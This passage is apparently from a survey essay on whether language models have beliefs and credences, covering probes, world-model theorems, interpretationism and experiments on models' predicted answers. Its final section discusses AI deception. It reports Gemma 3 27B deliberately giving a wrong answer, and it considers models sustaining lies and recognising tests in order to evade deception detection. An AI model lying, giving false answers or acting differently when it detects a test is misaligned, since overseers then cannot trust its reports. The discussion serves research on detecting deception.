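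The explanation assumes that the next move depends only on the board. If the training games came from players with different habits, the earlier moves would be evidence about who was playing, and an ideal predictor would also need a distribution over players.

Language models face a similar task when a text describes who lives where. Chalmers discusses Feng and colleagues' probes for such facts. Like the Othello probes, these recover a single answer and do not show how the model represents uncertainty. A better test for a distribution would use a text that leaves the answer open, such as "Greg lives in Italy or France", and then add evidence for one of the two countries.

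A board or scene found in the activations may also be inconsistent. Ehrlich and colleagues cite later work in which probes decoded world models that were incoherent or that the network failed to maintain.

### A theorem about general agents

Some researchers have tried to show that capable agents must have a model of the world whatever they are made of. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. Its assumptions about the environment are that

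- it has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions;
- the probabilities of moving between states never change.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals (n > 1) or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

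The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the robot's front door sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The robot will push the door ten times, and we close it after each success. With its first action, the robot must commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If k is 6, the door is more likely to open more than 6 times (65%). If k is 7, it is more likely to open at most 7 times (62%). An ideal robot therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 7. From this we can estimate, without looking inside the robot, that a push opens the door about 7 times in 10.

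If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with n = 101 and no failures, the bound is about 0.065. It shrinks as the agent succeeds at longer goals, but it can be large compared with a rare event's probability, so a highly capable agent may know nothing about some rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

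The "world model" in this theorem is knowledge of how the environment behaves, such as how often the door opens. It differs from a belief state, which concerns the environment's current state. An agent that sees everything does not need a belief state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes, and to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers how much we can learn about a partly informed agent from its bets. An agent that accepts an even bet that the door is locked could have a credence of 0.6 or 0.9, and offering the bet at several odds shows which.

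All these results concern information that an outsider can extract by asking an agent many questions. They would apply equally to a table that listed the right action for every goal and history. One could infer from such a table that the door opens 70% of the time, but the table may contain nothing that functions as this belief when the agent chooses. The patching experiments are more informative here because they identify a state inside the network and show that changing it changes the output.

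### The source of a text and the world it describes

The small transformers come closer to the possible-worlds account than anything else researchers have found in a network. They have an identifiable set of possibilities, a credence for each, and outputs that depend on those credences. Logical omniscience is also not a problem here, because three hidden states allow only eight propositions, including the one that is always true and the one that is never true, and the credence in each is just a sum of the credences in individual states.

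But researchers could find these belief states only because they knew the processes in advance and could calculate what the states should be. The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A process that generates ordinary English would have far more hidden states than a language model has activations, so the model could at best store a compressed version of the belief state. Nobody could calculate the correct version to compare it with. Ehrlich and colleagues say the pivotal next step is to find belief states without calculating the correct ones first.

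The possibilities are also states of whatever produces the text, which may differ from the states of the world that the text describes. Two states of the source count as different only if they lead to different text at some point. If the owner keeps a diary that never mentions the cellar or anything affected by it, a perfect predictor of the diary doesn't need a credence about whether the cellar is flooded, but it does need to track the owner's mood and style. Shai and colleagues likewise expect a model trained on many people's text to infer what kind of user wrote the text and what state that user is in.

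Facts about the world can still enter into a belief state when they affect what people write. Suppose the owner has to tell an insurance company whether the door was locked on the night of a burglary. An honest owner will tell the truth, and a dishonest one will write "locked" in any case. A predictor starts with equal credence in four possibilities and then reads "locked":

| Door | Owner | Credence before | Credence after |
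|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Honest | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Unlocked | Honest | 1/4 | 0 |
| Locked | Dishonest | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Unlocked | Dishonest | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The predictor's credence that the door was locked is now 2/3. But if the company asks the owner again, the predictor should be certain that the answer will be "locked", because the owner would write this in all three remaining cases. If a police report comes later in the text, the predictor needs the 2/3 credence to predict what the report will contain. If the text ends with the owner's letters, the predictor can predict every word without any credence about the door.

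A language model could therefore predict "the door was locked" with near certainty yet believe it only weakly or not at all. Similarly, a probe that responds to "the door was locked" might be detecting the model's credence about the door, its expectation about what the owner will write, or its estimate of what the owner thinks. These usually agree in honest text, so to distinguish them, experimenters would need texts where they differ because the speaker is lying or mistaken.

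Even a separate credence about the door would not settle whether the network has a belief about the door. In a network that only predicts text, this number helps to choose the next word, just as the number for the owner's honesty does. The network could track in the same way whether a door in a novel is locked. If the network also controls a robot, one can change its credence about the door and its expectation about the owner's words separately, and see which change makes the robot fetch the key.

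## Belief defined by what best predicts behaviour

If changing a robot's credence about the door makes it fetch the key, that is evidence that the credence works as a belief. Some philosophers go further and hold that a system's behaviour determines what it believes, whatever is going on inside. If they are right, we can find out what a language model believes without identifying a base set or the worlds it leaves open.

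### Interpreting a system as a rational agent

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs whose attribution best predicts and makes sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson, Dennett and Lewis developed different versions of it. Davidson imagined an interpreter who hears an unknown language and has to work out both what a speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes. A puzzling remark might come from an odd belief or an odd use of a word, so the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. Davidson also thought that only creatures with language have beliefs.

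Dennett's version covers far more. An interpreter treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, the system has those beliefs if such predictions reliably succeed. On this view, the designer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early" was reporting a belief, even though the program stored no such sentence. Lewis let the interpreter use all the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted, not only his behaviour.

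Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, as Stalnaker did. The formal accounts derive a system's other beliefs from a given set of sentences or worlds, whereas interpretationism can explain why the system has that set.

Interpretationists aim to predict behaviour well, so they have a reason to assume only as much logical ability as the system displays. Assuming perfect rationality would bring back logical omniscience, and it would also wrongly predict that every chess program always plays the best possible move.

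### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert is just being disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever the brain mechanism. He argues that, in the same way, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous is being disposed to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of a friend who buys a pair. Nobody could list all these dispositions, and each has exceptions. An alien with the same dispositions would have the same belief, even if its internal structure were completely different.

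Schwitzgebel's view differs from Davidson's and Dennett's because it includes conscious experience. Someone who avoided plaid dungarees but secretly delighted in seeing them would not clearly believe they were hideous. On his view, a system with no experiences would be at best an in-between case of a believer.

He expects scientists to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. To talk about these systems in the meantime, he defines "belief*" (with an asterisk), which leaves consciousness aside. A language model believes* P if, roughly,

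- it consistently answers P, or something equivalent, when asked directly;
- it often says P when P bears on another question;
- it rarely denies P, claims not to know it, or denies what straightforwardly follows from it;
- it commonly draws a straightforward conclusion from P and its other beliefs* when the conclusion matters to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

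The conditions require some inference, but because they use words like "commonly" and "straightforward", they fall well short of requiring closure. The conditions are deliberately vague, and Schwitzgebel thinks a belief attribution need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He decided that such models probably had no belief* about this, though they were much more consistent about Paris being the capital of France.

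There is a clearer reason to apply the concept of belief to robots. Suppose someone secretly moves a patient's pills, and a nursing robot goes to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks who moved them. The natural explanation is that the robot believed the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationism makes the existence of beliefs partly a matter of measurement, because attributions can predict well or badly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder measured how well a single credence predicts a language model's answers to different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

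- patients who may have chronic kidney disease, described by survey data such as age, weight and blood pressure history;
- games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who secretly has the role of werewolf;
- social science experiments, where the model has to predict which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs. Three reported how probable something was, as a number, a range and a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came with instructions on when to act, and one came without further instructions.

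These 12 consisted of four thresholds, each presented in three ways. Suppose a bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. For a model with credence p, the bet's average value is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). So for r = 4, the model should accept the bet if its credence is above 20%. It should make the same choice if it is told to screen patients with at least a 20% chance of disease, or that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. The other thresholds were 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

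Smolin and Wilder represent the model's credence about each case by a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each decision, they assume that

logit(probability of choosing "yes") = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The numbers α and β belong to the question, and z belongs to the case. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, for example, a model with a credence of 0.1 that the patient is ill recommends screening 16% of the time. At 0.2 it does so half the time, and at 0.5 it does so 94% of the time. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches at the threshold. For the numerical report, they assume that the reported probability averages out at z.

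Requiring β to be positive ensures that a higher credence in disease always makes screening more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, for instance by using a different decimal digit for each. The equations also treat the 16 answers as independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for all the correlation between them.

After fitting the equations to one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for each new case from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers.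 Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made almost no difference.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

These predictions used α and β values fitted to each question separately. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for every question and put the instructed threshold τ into the equation:

logit(probability of choosing "yes") = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

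They could then fit it to two ways of presenting the decision and predict the third, or fit it to two domains and predict the third, or change both at once. The predictions for the most capable models still ranked choices almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation, but those for weaker models were considerably less accurate than before. This is better evidence for a credence than the first test, because habits specific to kidney patients or to bets would not help predict the new answers.

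The weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently, often needing a higher credence to accept a bet than to act on the matching threshold. Smolin and Wilder think even these models may have degrees of belief, though not on the scale of the probabilities they report. Reluctance to bet could also be risk aversion, which is compatible with a definite credence. The strongest models showed little of this effect, and a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a credence inferred from all the other answers.

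The prompts told the models to reason in writing before answering, so a strong model could estimate the probability afresh each time and compare it with the threshold, without having any lasting belief about the patient. An interpretationist can accept this, because the model is still disposed to give the same range of answers, but it matters to anyone who hoped that z would correspond to something stored. The prompts also supplied the goals for most of the decisions, which makes credences easier to infer but does not show whether a model has goals of its own.

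Each case involved only one yes-or-no question, so the experiments do not show whether a model's credences in different propositions fit together. They also leave out uncertainty about questions whose possible answers the system has never considered. *Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) gives the example of Maria, a pupil who wonders which planet is the largest but has not yet learned any of the other planets' names. She is uncertain, but not because she has a credence in "Jupiter is the largest planet".

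Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which a program could read all 16 answers. This left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Evidence from inside and outside

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think there is better evidence that language models represent the world than that they have the stable dispositions belief requires. They argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have placed on representation: internal states should carry information, affect behaviour, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as evolution or training. For example, after researchers gave GPT-3 a few names for shades of red along with their colour codes, it could name shades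 of blue from their codes, apparently because it had learned from text how colours relate to one another.

A system might represent the world in this way and still act too erratically to have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, because a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently. They find coding agents more promising because these agents divide a task into parts, test their work and revise plans that fail. But users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts without memories of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a unified set of aims. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs.

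They expect faster progress if belief depends on internal representations, because researchers can inspect a network completely. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that inspection will be enough. What a probe finds depends partly on the categories its designers choose. In a network that plays Othello, for instance, classifying squares as black or white gives very different results from classifying them as "mine" or "yours".

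Their main objection is that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. The robot that moved quietly in case the alarm was on accepted that the alarm was on without believing it. Because acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief should change with the evidence, one has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what the system does to tell them apart.

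Friedman and Duede compare this with research on fish that sense their surroundings using electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish's responses to signals applied across the whole body. They did not realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers may need to know what a model does in many kinds of conversation before they know what to look for inside it.

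This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but a weaker one against interventions, which already test how an internal state affects behaviour. The belief-patching experiments fall short of Friedman and Duede's standard because they tested only one narrow kind of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder come closer, because they varied the penalties for errors while keeping the evidence about each patient the same. A single credence predicted a strong model's choices across these changes, as one would expect if the penalties affected its decisions but not its beliefs.

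Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many practical questions about language models without deciding whether the models have beliefs. They are not defending interpretationism. In one experiment they discuss, models first said whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After reading more about the issue or debating it, the models changed both their statements and their choices. Anyone deploying these models would want to know this, whether or not they think the models have beliefs.

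### The giant look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to behave like a believer without being one. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, because its programmers did all the thinking.

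If behaviour in conversation is all that matters, a machine that looks up its replies in a table of stored conversations has beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that behaviourists and interpretationists would similarly have to say that a block of balsa wood hates plaid dungarees if it somehow always behaved like a person who hates them. On his own view, an unconscious machine of this kind would be at best an in-between believer, though nothing in his definition of belief* seems to exclude it. It is unclear whether the machine has beliefs on the derivability account, because some of the stored conversations contain "the door is locked", others contain "the door is not locked", and the machine derives nothing from either.

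Interpretationists can reply that no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 30 words. Even if only one in a million made sense, the sensible ones would outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that converses this well has to work out its replies. But this shows only that behaviour is good evidence of what goes on inside. A definition should also give the right answer about a table that is merely conceivable, so an interpretationist has to either accept that the table has beliefs or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour.

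Some sceptics say that language models are like the table, because they memorise text and apply shallow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein point to experiments in which networks did more than this. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and a network trained only on games with three of these openings played equally well after the fourth. Another network, trained to do a kind of addition, first memorised its examples and failed on new ones. It later learned a general method, and the memorised answers disappeared. These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, but they show that training a network to predict can produce more than a list of replies.

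*Belief* may also be a less demanding concept than the critics assume. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) calls it "shallow", meaning that whether it applies depends little on a system's inner workings. If that is right, a language model that only predicts the next token could still have beliefs. The same paper suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so that a language model can count as having belief-like states without being on a par with a person or a thermostat.

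### Weights, conversations and personas

A company may run thousands of conversations at once from the same model weights. The model might be trying to win at chess in one and writing a poem in another. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session could be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The apparent instability of one believer would then be disagreement between several. They also consider the opposite possibility, that a single believer with a steady aim, such as pleasing users, says different things to different people without believing all of them.

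Smolin and Wilder tested how much belief varies between conversations. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a final number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece helped to predict answers given after another, but usually less well than they predicted other answers given after the same piece.

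To predict a model's behaviour, it helps to attribute lasting beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to its weights, and other beliefs to a particular conversation. For example, to predict whether a model will vote to eliminate a player in Werewolf, we should also read what it has just written about that player.

Another candidate is a persona, a character the model presents that may recur in many conversations. If a model plays a doctor in 1850, we can predict its remarks better by assuming the character believes that bad air causes cholera than by relying on the model's statements about cholera elsewhere. But *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that comparisons with role-play usually presuppose someone who plays the role. An actor playing the doctor has beliefs of his own, which explain why he leaves the stage when the fire alarm rings. Whether a language model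 has comparable beliefs depends on how it behaves when there is a reason to drop the character.

### Deception and contradictory statements

Deception is, roughly, trying to make someone believe something the deceiver does not believe. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues make this precise in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) by defining belief in terms of behaviour. They say an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, provided that observing whether it is true would affect how it acts. Under this definition, a system that says one thing but acts as though the opposite were true believes the opposite.

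Such a definition is hard to apply when a model asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. They suggest that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself, so that its answer was honest.

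In a test from the MASK collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knew about a security incident, but Gemini assured the visiting President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest. But Gemini wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's posture and tone of voice. Across MASK prompts, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing.

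Whether either statement is a lie depends on who the believer is:

| Believer | "I am Qwen" | "All documents are secure" |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Conflicts with what the model says about itself elsewhere | No prior belief, as the documents are invented |
| This conversation | Apparently sincere | Apparently fiction, with no intent to deceive the user |
| The persona | Sincere | A lie to the President |

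A model can also give a false answer without trying to deceive anyone. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. It knew the answer was wrong, but it is very unlikely to have been trying to mislead the user, because it immediately said that the answer was wrong.

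The three definitions also treat contradictory statements differently. Suppose the house robot tells its owner that the alarm is off and tells a visitor that it is on. On the derivability account, the robot may believe both statements, in which case the definition does not identify either as the lie. On the possible-worlds account, it normally believes at most one, but we need to know which worlds it leaves open to say which. An interpretationist would look at what else the robot does. If it avoids the motion sensors when it is alone at night, it probably believes that the alarm is on and misled its owner.

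This method is least reliable when a model is keeping up a lie, which is when we most need it. Smith and colleagues note that questioning a model is often a good way to find out what it believes, but not in this case. We then have to infer its belief from how it behaves in other situations, where, as with Qwen, the prompt may have changed the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder's method has the same limitation. If a model consistently pretended to think that a patient was healthy, a single credence could predict all 16 of its answers, but it would be the credence the model was pretending to have.

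An interpretationist can say that the model's real belief would show in some untried situation, perhaps one where it had nothing to gain from lying. But a model capable of such a lie might recognise that situation as a test. Internal evidence could then help if researchers found a state that tracked the patient's illness while every answer denied it, and showed that changing this state changed how the model lied.
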